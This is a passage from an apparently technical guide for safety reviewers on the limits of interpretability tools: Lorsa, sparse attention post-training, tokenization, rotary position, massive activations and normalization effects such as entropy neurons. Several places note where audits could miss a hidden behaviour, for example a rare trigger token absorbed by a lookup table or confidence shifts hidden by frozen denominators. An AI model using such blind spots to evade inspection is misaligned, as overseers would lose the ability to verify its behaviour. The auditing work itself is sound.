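Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the heads of a layer with thousands of smaller ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, gave each Lorsa head an OV circuit of rank 1, so that it reads one direction of the stream at earlier positions and writes one direction at the current position. Its activation is a single number,

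$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\,(\bar{x}_j \cdot w_v)$$

and each term in the sum shows how much position $j$ contributed. Only the heads with the largest activations at a position write to the output. Training minimizes the squared difference between the output of the Lorsa layer and that of the original attention layer.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 attention heads in each layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active per token. Each group of 128 heads shares one QK circuit, so each layer has 256 different QK circuits. Across all 32 layers, the Lorsa modules have more than 16 billion parameters, twice the size of the model.

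Many of the resulting units are easy to interpret. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In automated ratings on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

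He et al. also report that about a quarter of their units draw on several of the original heads. This is consistent with attention superposition, but as with the MTCs, a learned dictionary can split or combine behaviours in ways the model doesn't.

Unlike an MTC, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. Developers can use it to study why a unit attends where it does, but the explanation is about Lorsa and may not hold for the original model. In the earlier example, two heads would both copy "Sally" for different reasons. Training rewards Lorsa for matching the output, so it favors the right reason only if the training text contains enough cases where the two heads' outputs differ. He and colleagues found that Lorsa's QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. A developer who explains an attention pattern with Lorsa should therefore test the explanation on the original model.

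The Lorsa paper lists further problems. Most Lorsa heads are never active. OpenMOSS later traced inactive units like these mainly to the low-rank structure of attention outputs, which lie mostly within a subspace of the stream. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of SAEs on the same layer, so each tool is a weaker check on the other than it seems. Heads in a group share QK circuits, so it is uncertain whether an analyst can interpret them separately. Each Lorsa module covers only one layer, so it would miss a unit spread over two.

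### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which use Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April that anyone can generate graphs from such models for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Its example is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For each Lorsa head, the graph lists the individual query and key features, and the query-key pairs, that contributed most to the attention score.

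As described, this tool covers more of the model than any other public tool, but neither the announcement nor its Neuronpedia page gives a reconstruction error, a replacement score or a completeness score. A reviewer has to get these from the OpenMOSS paper, *Bridging the Attention Gap*, or measure them on the released weights.

A complete replacement model could score below the 0.617 that Zhuo and colleagues reported for their transcoders and still explain more of the computation. In a graph with frozen attention, only the MLPs have error nodes, because the original heads carry everything else exactly. When Lorsa replaces the heads, whatever it misses also counts as error.

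### Training the model to attend less

All the methods so far take the model as it is. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the model instead. They put a gate on every connection between two tokens, which is either open or closed:

$$G_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j G_{i,j}\,a_{i,j}\,v_j$$

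Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the head's query, key and value. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to the model's prediction loss staying below a target. A multiplier automatically increases the pressure for fewer open gates while the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss rises above the target.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
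|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |

This leaves GPT-2 with fewer than ten open connections per head in a text of 64 tokens. The sparse models' circuits also needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on tasks such as copying a name. On one copying prompt, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9.

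Attribution graphs benefited similarly. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2, but not on OLMo, because of the compute required. Over ten graphs, 90% of the influence behind an average edge passed through 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version than in the original. Computing this for one graph took several minutes with the sparse version instead of several hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query-key pairs in the sparse version carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer, while the original model used more than forty heads.

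The drawback is that the sparse model is a different model from the original. It scores about as well on benchmarks, but the training may have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one, so a circuit found in the sparse model is weak evidence of how the original reaches the same answer. The method is therefore useful for a safety argument mainly if the developer deploys the sparse model. Draye and colleagues leave open how the method performs on larger models and on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

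### What remains unexplained

| Method | What moved | Which heads moved it | Why they attended there | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | read | varies by prompt | no | 18-layer model |
| Multi-token transcoder | replaced | fixed mixture for each feature | no | 18-layer model |
| QK attribution with head loadings | read, layer by layer | yes, for each edge | pairs of features, for each score | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
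| Lorsa | replaced | by its own small heads | in terms of its own QK circuits | Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3-1.7B with transcoders |
| Sparse post-training | needs another tool | fewer heads to check | needs another tool | GPT-2, OLMo-7B |

Every entry in the fourth column concerns scores. The attention weight also depends on the scores at all other positions, and no method here fully explains that dependence. Contrasting two positions helps when only those two matter. But if one position scores 5 higher than each of 1,999 others, its weight is about 148 times that of any other position and still only 7% of the total, because the small weights of the others add up. Sparse post-training doesn't remove this effect, since the softmax runs over all positions before the gates close.

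Heads could also use the competition to implement rules such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that their analysis can't detect such rules because it examines one connection at a time. On some topic, a model might use such a rule to follow the system prompt if there is one and the user otherwise. On a prompt with both, the attributions would show why the system prompt scored highly but not that the model would otherwise have followed the user.

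Inhibition is a related gap. When a sentence lists five cities as belonging to a country and one of them doesn't, one of Haiku's heads attends from the country to the foreign city. Luger and colleagues generated 185 such sentences, and the foreign city received the most attention in 98% of them. The head's query for a country points away from the keys of that country's own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly unrelated to the keys of other cities (+0.01). The foreign city therefore receives the most attention because the head suppresses attention to the others. A list of the largest positive terms in the foreign city's score would miss this suppression. QK attribution does produce the negative terms at the other positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so someone has to look for them manually.

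Some heads may also compare so many directions at once that they have no short explanation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple QK features, each of which matches one direction on the query side with one on the key side. They struggled to get the normalized error down to 0.25 without many active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. Lorsa's accuracy also dropped when its developers reduced the dimension of its QK circuits.

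The last limit is scale. Outside Anthropic, the largest models in the table have 7 and 8 billion parameters. The texts are also short. Lorsa's training texts for Llama had 1,024 tokens, and Luger and colleagues describe heads that attend over long distances as little studied. In an agent's transcript of 10,000 tokens, each head scores about 50 million pairs of positions, and Llama has 1,024 heads. Nobody will expand all of those scores, so a coverage table should mark attention as "explained" only for the prompts and edges that the analysts examined.

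## Checking embeddings, position information and excluded tokens

Every path traced backward through an attribution graph eventually ends at an error node or a token embedding. Ameisen and colleagues treat embeddings as source nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. This is reasonable because no computation comes before the embeddings in the forward pass, but it also means that each token enters the analysis as one undivided node.

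The edge from the embedding at position $i$ to a feature $v$ is

$$A_{i \to v} = W_E(t_i)\,J\,e_v$$

where $J$ plays the same role as in the edges between features. The result is a single number. Suppose the embedding of "Sally" has one component that it shares with other first names and another that it shares with words beginning with S. The graph would then have edges from the same node to a "first name" feature and to a "begins with S" feature, and it would not separate the two components. An analyst can recover some of this structure by computing the edge for every token in the vocabulary, as Dunefsky and colleagues did when they found a feature for surname endings. This works best in the first layers, because further on $J$ depends on the prompt.

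### Joining word pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and a model's early layers join the pieces into a representation of the whole word. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022, when researchers found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer, so a tool won't necessarily find it in only one.

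Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B joins the pieces of a word. They split words that the model normally receives as one token into two pieces, then compared the stream near the end of the model at the second piece with the stream for the intact word. Some splits worked much better than others. With "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions were almost the same as for "advanced". With "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" had begun a new word.

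The researchers then paired successful and failed splits. "Po|or" succeeded and "err|or" failed, but both end in the piece "or", so any difference at that position must have come through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the current piece.

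Longer words take more layers to assemble. Two-piece words were 80% complete after three layers, and six-piece words after seven. An SAE trained on the residual stream after the first layer would therefore mostly find pieces of words. A reviewer looking for a word in any SAE dictionary should check the word's last piece.

Freezing attention is less of a problem here than in the Aunt Sally prompt, because the signal travelled almost entirely in the value vectors. Copying queries, keys or attention patterns made little difference. A graph can therefore show which piece contributed to the word.

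Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens. Many technical terms and names have no single-token form, including the names of dangerous chemicals that a safety reviewer may want to find.

### How much of a dictionary restates the current token

Even deep in a model, the stream at a position often resembles what the current token would produce without any context. Common tokens also make up much of the training data, so an SAE can reduce its error by learning features for them. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimated that in one widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. These features are correct, but a reviewer learns little from them that the text doesn't already show.

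Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector per token, which they add to the SAE's output:

$$\hat{x}_i = f_i W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t_i)$$

Each entry in the table starts as the activation the model produces for that token alone, after the marker that begins a text. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. Across the layers tested, they reached the ordinary SAE's final error 6 to 10 times faster in training. In Pythia-1.4B, inserting an ordinary SAE at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for an SAE with the table. At layer 20, the figures were 15.5% and 12.1%. Dooms and Wilhelm trained the Pythia SAEs only briefly, so the Pythia figures are preliminary.

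For Llama-3.1-8B, the table would hold 525 million numbers, about twice as many as an SAE with 32,000 features. Not all later suites have adopted the idea, and *Qwen-Scope* still has ordinary top-k SAEs. The GPT-2 estimates come from a small model, so a reviewer would have to measure the share of token features again for a newer suite.

A lookup table also creates a new gap in coverage. Its entries include whatever the model computes from a token alone, and they have no features to inspect. If one rare token triggered a hidden behaviour, the table could absorb that token's representation, and training would put little pressure on the SAE to learn a feature for it.

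### Position enters through a rotation

Older models such as GPT-2 add a vector for each position to the token embedding, so the stream contains position information from the start. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models instead use rotary encoding, the rotation of queries and keys mentioned earlier. Each head applies this rotation after reading the stream, using an angle proportional to the token's position.

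Take a head with only two dimensions and a rotation of 30° per position. A query $(2, 0)$ at position 7 turns by 210° and becomes $(-1.73, -1)$. A key $(1, 0)$ at position 5 turns by 150° and becomes $(-0.87, 0.5)$. Their dot product is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, whereas without rotation it would be 2. At positions 107 and 105 the result is again 1, because only the difference between the two angles matters:

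$$q_i R_{i-j}\, k_j^{\top} = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert \cos\big(\phi + 30^{\circ}(i-j)\big)$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for the distance $i-j$, and $\phi$ is the angle from key to query before rotation. The table gives the scores for this key and a second key that starts 30° further round.

| Distance from query to key | Key $(1, 0)$ | Key $(0.87, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.73 |
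| 1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1.73 |

The second column peaks at distance 1. If every token's key has this component, the head favours the previous token whatever the words are, even though no feature in the stream represents "previous token". A real Llama head has 64 such pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds, which allows much sharper peaks. Busigin and Pinter suspect, but have not tested, that this is why the rotary models they studied join word pieces within one to five layers, while models with learned position vectors take five to ten.

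An SAE on the stream can decode both vectors perfectly and still not show why the score is 1.73 at one distance and −2 at another. QK attribution therefore needs the rotation in the middle of its product:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\bar{x}_i\,W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^{\top}\,\bar{x}_j^{\top}$$

Each pair of features now has a different weight at each distance. In the earlier example with "Sally" and "Tom", the match between "a name comes next" and "first name" contributed the same amount to both scores and cancelled. With rotation, it would generally not cancel, because the names are at different distances. The product of the two bias terms also varies with distance, so it may include a preference for recent tokens. An analyst who lists only pairs of features would miss that preference.

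Kamath and colleagues note that rotary encoding brings in positional information from outside the residual stream. They expect their method to extend to this information, but they leave positional effects to future work, including how the model would use the position of "Sally" to select the most recent title if the text contained several.

The stream does contain positional information in these models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted a token's position from middle-layer activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with scores of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A head whose output depends on distance can write positional information to the stream. A dictionary can contain features for that information, but those features don't describe the rotation inside later attention scores.

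### Very large activations and attention sinks

In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. These massive activations occur in a few dimensions of the residual stream and at a few positions, usually including the first token. Early MLPs produce them, and they cause attention heads to focus on those positions, which researchers call attention sinks.

A common explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head always has to attend to something. Suppose a sink scores 8 and a hundred other tokens score 0. The sink then gets 97% of the weight, and if its value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the stream. The sink in effect sets a threshold that another token's score has to exceed to get most of the weight. If one of them scores 12, for example, it gets 98%.

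In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan found that 0.8% of the activations at layer 7 were more than 20 times as long as the median. The texts had at most 128 tokens, so this is about one activation per text. A single direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance with these activations included, but only 2.9% without them. A rough calculation from these shares puts the large activations about 200 times as far from the average as ordinary ones.

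Delisle and Tan also measured how well a model predicts without this dominant direction. In one test, they replaced the stream's component along the direction in a middle layer with its average, taken either over all tokens or over tokens at the same position. In another, they removed the direction from the output of a single earlier MLP. The table gives the prediction loss in nats, and the last column shows the higher loss from the two MLPs tested.

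| Model | Intact | Overall average | Average for the position | Removed from one MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 10.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 10.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 3.00 |

Guessing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8, so removing one direction from one MLP output nearly destroys the model's ability to predict text. Putting the direction back in the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, which suggests that the layers in between depend on it.

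The column for position averages shows why leaving out the first token can be harmless. Llama normally starts every text with the same marker, which can attend only to itself, so the marker's stream is identical for every prompt and carries no information about it. Leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen therefore also has massive activations at other positions, where the tokens may be part of the user's text.

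Activations also depend on whether the input includes the start marker. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma 2 models only when the input included it, and all the Gemma models tested predicted text worse without it. When Delisle and Tan left the marker out for Llama, the dominant direction still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position. A tool tested on text with a start marker may therefore read very different activations in a system that omits it.

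### Which tokens the suites leave out

Developers have a good reason to exclude massive activations from dictionary training, because these activations dominate the squared error. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B on all tokens. These SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In the five most affected models, about 47 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match in a second training run. Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the models with this problem, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. However, the dominant direction then bypasses the dictionary and, as with a lookup table, has no features.

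The main public suites exclude tokens instead:

| Suite | Left out of training | Where this is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | start and end markers, padding | Lieberum and colleagues, who also leave them out of the evaluation |
| Gemma Scope 2 | start and end markers, padding | Delisle and Tan's description |
| Llama Scope | start and end markers | He and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | activations of extreme length, most often at the first token | the Qwen team's report, which gives no cutoff |

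*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also leaves out the start marker and padding for its SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

Excluding an end marker could lose more information than excluding a start marker, because an end marker can attend to all the text before it. A filter based on length is harder to check because it could remove a token anywhere in a document.

A dictionary still produces features for the kinds of token its training excluded. Delisle and Tan found that a Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 7 left 24% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens, but 102% when the extreme activations were included, which is worse than predicting the average every time. At layer 18, including them lowered the unexplained variance from 33% to 23%, although the error outside the dominant direction became enormous. A single reconstruction score can make the tool look either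 better or worse than it is on ordinary tokens.

### Questions to ask of the documentation

1. Does the tool decompose token embeddings, or does it treat each token as one source node?
2. What is the first layer with features, and has the model joined word pieces by then? Did the analysts look at the last piece of each word?
3. Does any part of the reconstruction bypass the features, for example through a lookup table or a direction that the developer adds back?
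4. If the tool explains attention scores, does it include the rotation, and at which distances between tokens did the analysts test the explanation?
5. Which tokens did the developer leave out of training, and by what rule? If the rule depends on length, what is the cutoff, and which tokens in the safety tests exceed it?
6. Do the reconstruction scores include the excluded tokens, and how large is the error outside the dominant direction?
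7. Does the deployed system use the same start, end and chat markers as the text on which the developer trained and tested the tool?

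## Checking normalization and the last layers

None of the seven tools in the coverage table decodes the normalization denominators, and attribution graphs hold them constant. But a model can change how confident its predictions are by changing a denominator. In several models, neurons in the last layer do this, and many tools stop reading before that layer.

### Which parts of normalization fold into the weights

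GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

RMSNorm, which Llama uses, leaves out the mean and the bias. An analyst can fold most of LayerNorm into the neighbouring matrices without changing the model's output. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and then by a matrix $W$ is the same as multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$, and $\beta$ adds a constant $\beta W$ to the next layer's bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the analyst can instead subtract it from everything that components write to the residual stream.

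The division does not fold, because the denominator depends on the whole vector and differs from token to token. Batch normalization, an alternative, uses fixed constants after training, so it folds completely.

### A component that no token reads

A toy model has a residual stream of only three numbers. It has received a harmful request and is about to produce the first word of its reply. The model applies RMSNorm with every weight equal to 1, and we ignore $\varepsilon$. The logit for "Sorry" is three times the first normalized coordinate, and the logit for "Sure" is three times the second. The unembedding gives the third coordinate zero weight for every token.

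If the final stream is $(5, 1, 1)$, its root mean square is $\sqrt{27/3} = 3$ and the logits are 5 and 1. The other rows of the table add something to the third coordinate.

| Final stream | Denominator | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "Sure" | Probability of "Sure" | Logits if the denominator stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 1, 1)$ | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.8% | 5 and 1 |
| $(5, 1, 7)$ | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 8.3% | 5 and 1 |
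| $(5, 1, 11)$ | 7 | 2.14 | 0.43 | 15.3% | 5 and 1 |

In the second row, "Sure" is more than four times as likely as in the first, even though its logit is lower. "Sorry" is still the most likely word. With a frozen denominator, the added component would have no effect.

If $u$ is any vector that the unembedding does not read, adding it to the stream $x$ multiplies every logit by

$$\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)}{\mathrm{rms}(x+u)}$$

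where rms is the root mean square. This is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature, a setting that divides all logits by the same number before the softmax. In the second row of the table, that number is 5/3.

### Entropy neurons

Earlier researchers noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's last MLP with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these neurons work through the final normalization, much like the third coordinate in the example. They are called entropy neurons, after entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

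GPT-2 small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could read every direction of the residual stream. But a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a matrix reads them, showed that the singular values drop sharply to almost zero for roughly the last dozen directions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the final denominator recomputed, which gives the neuron's total effect, and once with it held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct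 effect was only a small fraction of it.

The share of the effect that passes through the denominator is

$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The LLaMA2 result is the most relevant to current models because LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm. However, the largest model in the study has 7 billion parameters, and the share varies enough between model families that assuming either figure for another model is risky.

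Part of the variation may come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The dropout version's unembedding had a more distinct set of directions that it barely reads. The researchers suspect that dropout encourages entropy neurons, but they don't rule out such neurons in models trained without it.

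### What the neurons respond to

Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. Across many tokens, suppressing the neuron slightly improved correct predictions but greatly increased the loss on confident errors.

The neuron is especially active when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. On the second pass, they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%, so the artificial repetition exaggerates the effect.

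Much of this response comes from an induction head in the sixth layer. When the researchers forced the head to attend to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead fixed the head's output at its average during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal of repetition, not to the particular words. A graph with frozen denominators could show the route from head to neuron, but not what the neuron did to the output.

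### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. If such a neuron adds $c \ln f_i$ to the logit of token $i$, where $f_i$ is the token's frequency, the new probabilities satisfy

$$p_i' \propto p_i\,f_i^{\,c}$$

Suppose $c = -0.1$ and one token is a thousand times as frequent as another. The neuron then multiplies the odds of the common token relative to the rare one by $1000^{-0.1}$, which is about one half.

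When a model has little information about the next token, its predictions tend to approach the overall token frequencies. In Pythia 410M, increasing the activation of neuron 417 in the last layer moves the predictions closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

They tested the token-frequency neurons the same way as entropy neurons, except that they held the logits' component along the frequency direction constant instead of the denominator. In Pythia 1B, the strongest token-frequency neurons changed the distance between the predictions and the token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect than token-frequency neurons.

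### Why attribution misses them

Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding, using the denominator recorded on that prompt. The result is close to zero for an entropy neuron because the unembedding barely reads what the neuron writes. If a neuron wrote $(0, 0, 6)$ in the second row of the example, its attribution to both words would be zero, but removing the neuron would raise the logit of "Sorry" from 3 to 5.

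An attribution graph has the same problem, because its edges to the output also use recorded denominators. The neuron, or a transcoder feature that imitates it, would have only very weak edges to the logits, and pruning would probably remove it. In a feature dictionary, its list of promoted tokens would look like noise.

Token-frequency neurons change the logits directly, so freezing the denominator does not hide them. They are still easy to overlook in a graph that ends at a few logits, because each change is small and spread over the whole vocabulary. An edge to "Sorry" would show only a slight effect on that word's logit. To see what the neuron does, a reader needs to compare its effect on all logits with the token frequencies.

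### Removing normalization from trained models

One way to test how much normalization matters is to remove it. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced $\sigma$ in GPT-2 small with a constant, its average over a few texts. LayerNorm's remaining operations are all linear. Making this change everywhere at once damaged the model beyond recovery, so he removed the normalization steps one at a time and trained the model further after each, using about 500 million tokens in total. He temporarily gave the first token and end-of-text markers their own constant because their activations are much larger.

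On OpenWebText, the best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 given the same extra training. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model by about a fifth, from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL. They removed the normalization steps before the MLPs first, then those before queries and keys, then those before values, and the final one last. An extra term in the training loss kept the length of the stream similar at all positions. The table gives the losses on a version of The Pile without tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

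| GPT-2 version | Original | Extra training only | No LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The increase in loss is small and does not seem to grow with model size, although longer training did not remove it. On the unfiltered Pile, however, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 texts caused this. They contained characters, such as form feeds and tabs, that were not in the extra training data, and the model's loss on some individual tokens reached the millions.

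Normalization ordinarily makes such losses impossible. Before its learned weights are applied, RMSNorm produces a vector of length at most $\sqrt{d}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of that token's unembedding vector (with $\gamma$ folded in). Replacing $\sigma$ with a constant removes this limit. The failure did not show up in average loss on familiar text, but a safety reviewer has to consider unfamiliar text too.

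### What removal did to attribution and confidence

Without LayerNorm, direct logit attribution is exact because the final step is linear. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the real effect of removing each attention head's output from the final stream, on 1,000 texts. The average error was 49% of the average effect size in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in a model that had extra training but kept LayerNorm, and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. Freezing the LayerNorm denominator can therefore give misleading results even for ordinary heads. Some of the error may come from shifts shared by all logits. The softmax ignores these shifts, so the error in the probabilities could be smaller.

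They expected attribution patching to improve as well. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. On 480 prompts about who gave something to whom, its estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. Other nonlinear parts must cause most of its errors, at least on this task, so recomputing the denominators would not fix every gradient-based estimate.

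Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium disabled its entropy neurons. Fixing any of the three strongest at its average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The removal also lowered the average entropy of the predictions from 2.86 to 2.53 and made the model overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval). Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the neurons' function explains only part of the overconfidence.

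Heimersheim argued that frozen denominators are unlikely to hide important behaviour, because removing normalization raises the model's loss only slightly. The later findings weaken this argument. They show that a model can learn to predict text without normalization, but also that the original model was using normalization to control its confidence. A model can lose that control and still have a low average loss. A developer who wants to rely on exact attributions from a model without normalization would have to deploy that model, and Heimersheim does not expect anyone to do this in production.

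### Errors in the size of effects

Denominators matter in earlier layers too. If a small vector $\delta$ enters the stream, the output of RMSNorm changes by about

$$\Delta N(x) \approx \frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \odot \left[\delta - \frac{x\cdot\delta}{d\,\mathrm{rms}(x)^2}\,x\right]$$

A graph with frozen denominators keeps the first term in the brackets and drops the second. The dropped term cancels any part of $\delta$ that points along the stream. For example, if we double the stream from $(5, 1, 1)$ to $(10, 2, 2)$, the logits stay at 5 and 1, but a calculation with the old denominator gives 10 and 2.

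Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the dropped term is why their local replacement model predicted the direction of effects better than it predicted their size. This explanation is plausible but untested, and reconstruction errors that build up across layers could also be a cause. Repeating the comparison with denominators that are recomputed instead of frozen would help separate the two causes.

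The stream's growth makes the dropped term more important. In many models, including their 18-layer one, the residual stream's length grows exponentially with depth. One proposed reason is that later layers can weaken old information by writing larger vectors instead of cancelling it. If the stream becomes ten times as long while a feature's contribution stays the same, later layers receive that feature at a tenth of its former strength. A frozen graph includes this reduction in its edges but does not attribute it to the components that lengthened the stream. Switching those components off would strengthen the old feature in the original model but leave it unchanged in the graph.

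### The layers after the last dictionary

Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 27B model stop at layer 34, leaving the last 11 layers unread. For the instruction-tuned 9B model, they leave the last 10 unread. An answer can still change a lot in those layers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, some features promote answers of roughly the right size and others promote answers with the right last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features for the complete sum until the very last layers. A tool that stopped earlier would show several partial answers but could miss how the model combined them.

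Suites that cover every layer include a dictionary for the last one, but its errors can matter, as the plural-verb test in Gemma 2 2B showed. A developer should check how well this dictionary reconstructs directions that the unembedding barely reads. Training on squared error weights these directions the same as any others, so a good dictionary may contain unrecognized features for entropy neurons.

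### Logit caps

Some models change the logits again before the softmax. Gemma 2 applies a soft cap,

$$\ell' = c\,\tanh(\ell/c)$$

with $c = 30$ for the final logits. The cap hardly changes small logits and keeps all of them between −30 and 30. It never changes their order, but it brings large logits closer together.

A cap gives the model another way to control confidence, which is to add the same number to every logit. Without a cap, this shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, and analysts often ignore it. In a capped model, logits of 10 and 6 become 9.6 and 5.9, and the first token gets 98% of the two tokens' combined probability. If a neuron adds 20 to both logits, the cap turns 30 and 26 into 22.8 and 21.0, and the first token's share falls to 86%. An analyst who subtracts the average logit before looking for effects would miss this neuron. For capped models, the coverage table needs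 separate rows for the logits before and after the cap.

### Sampling

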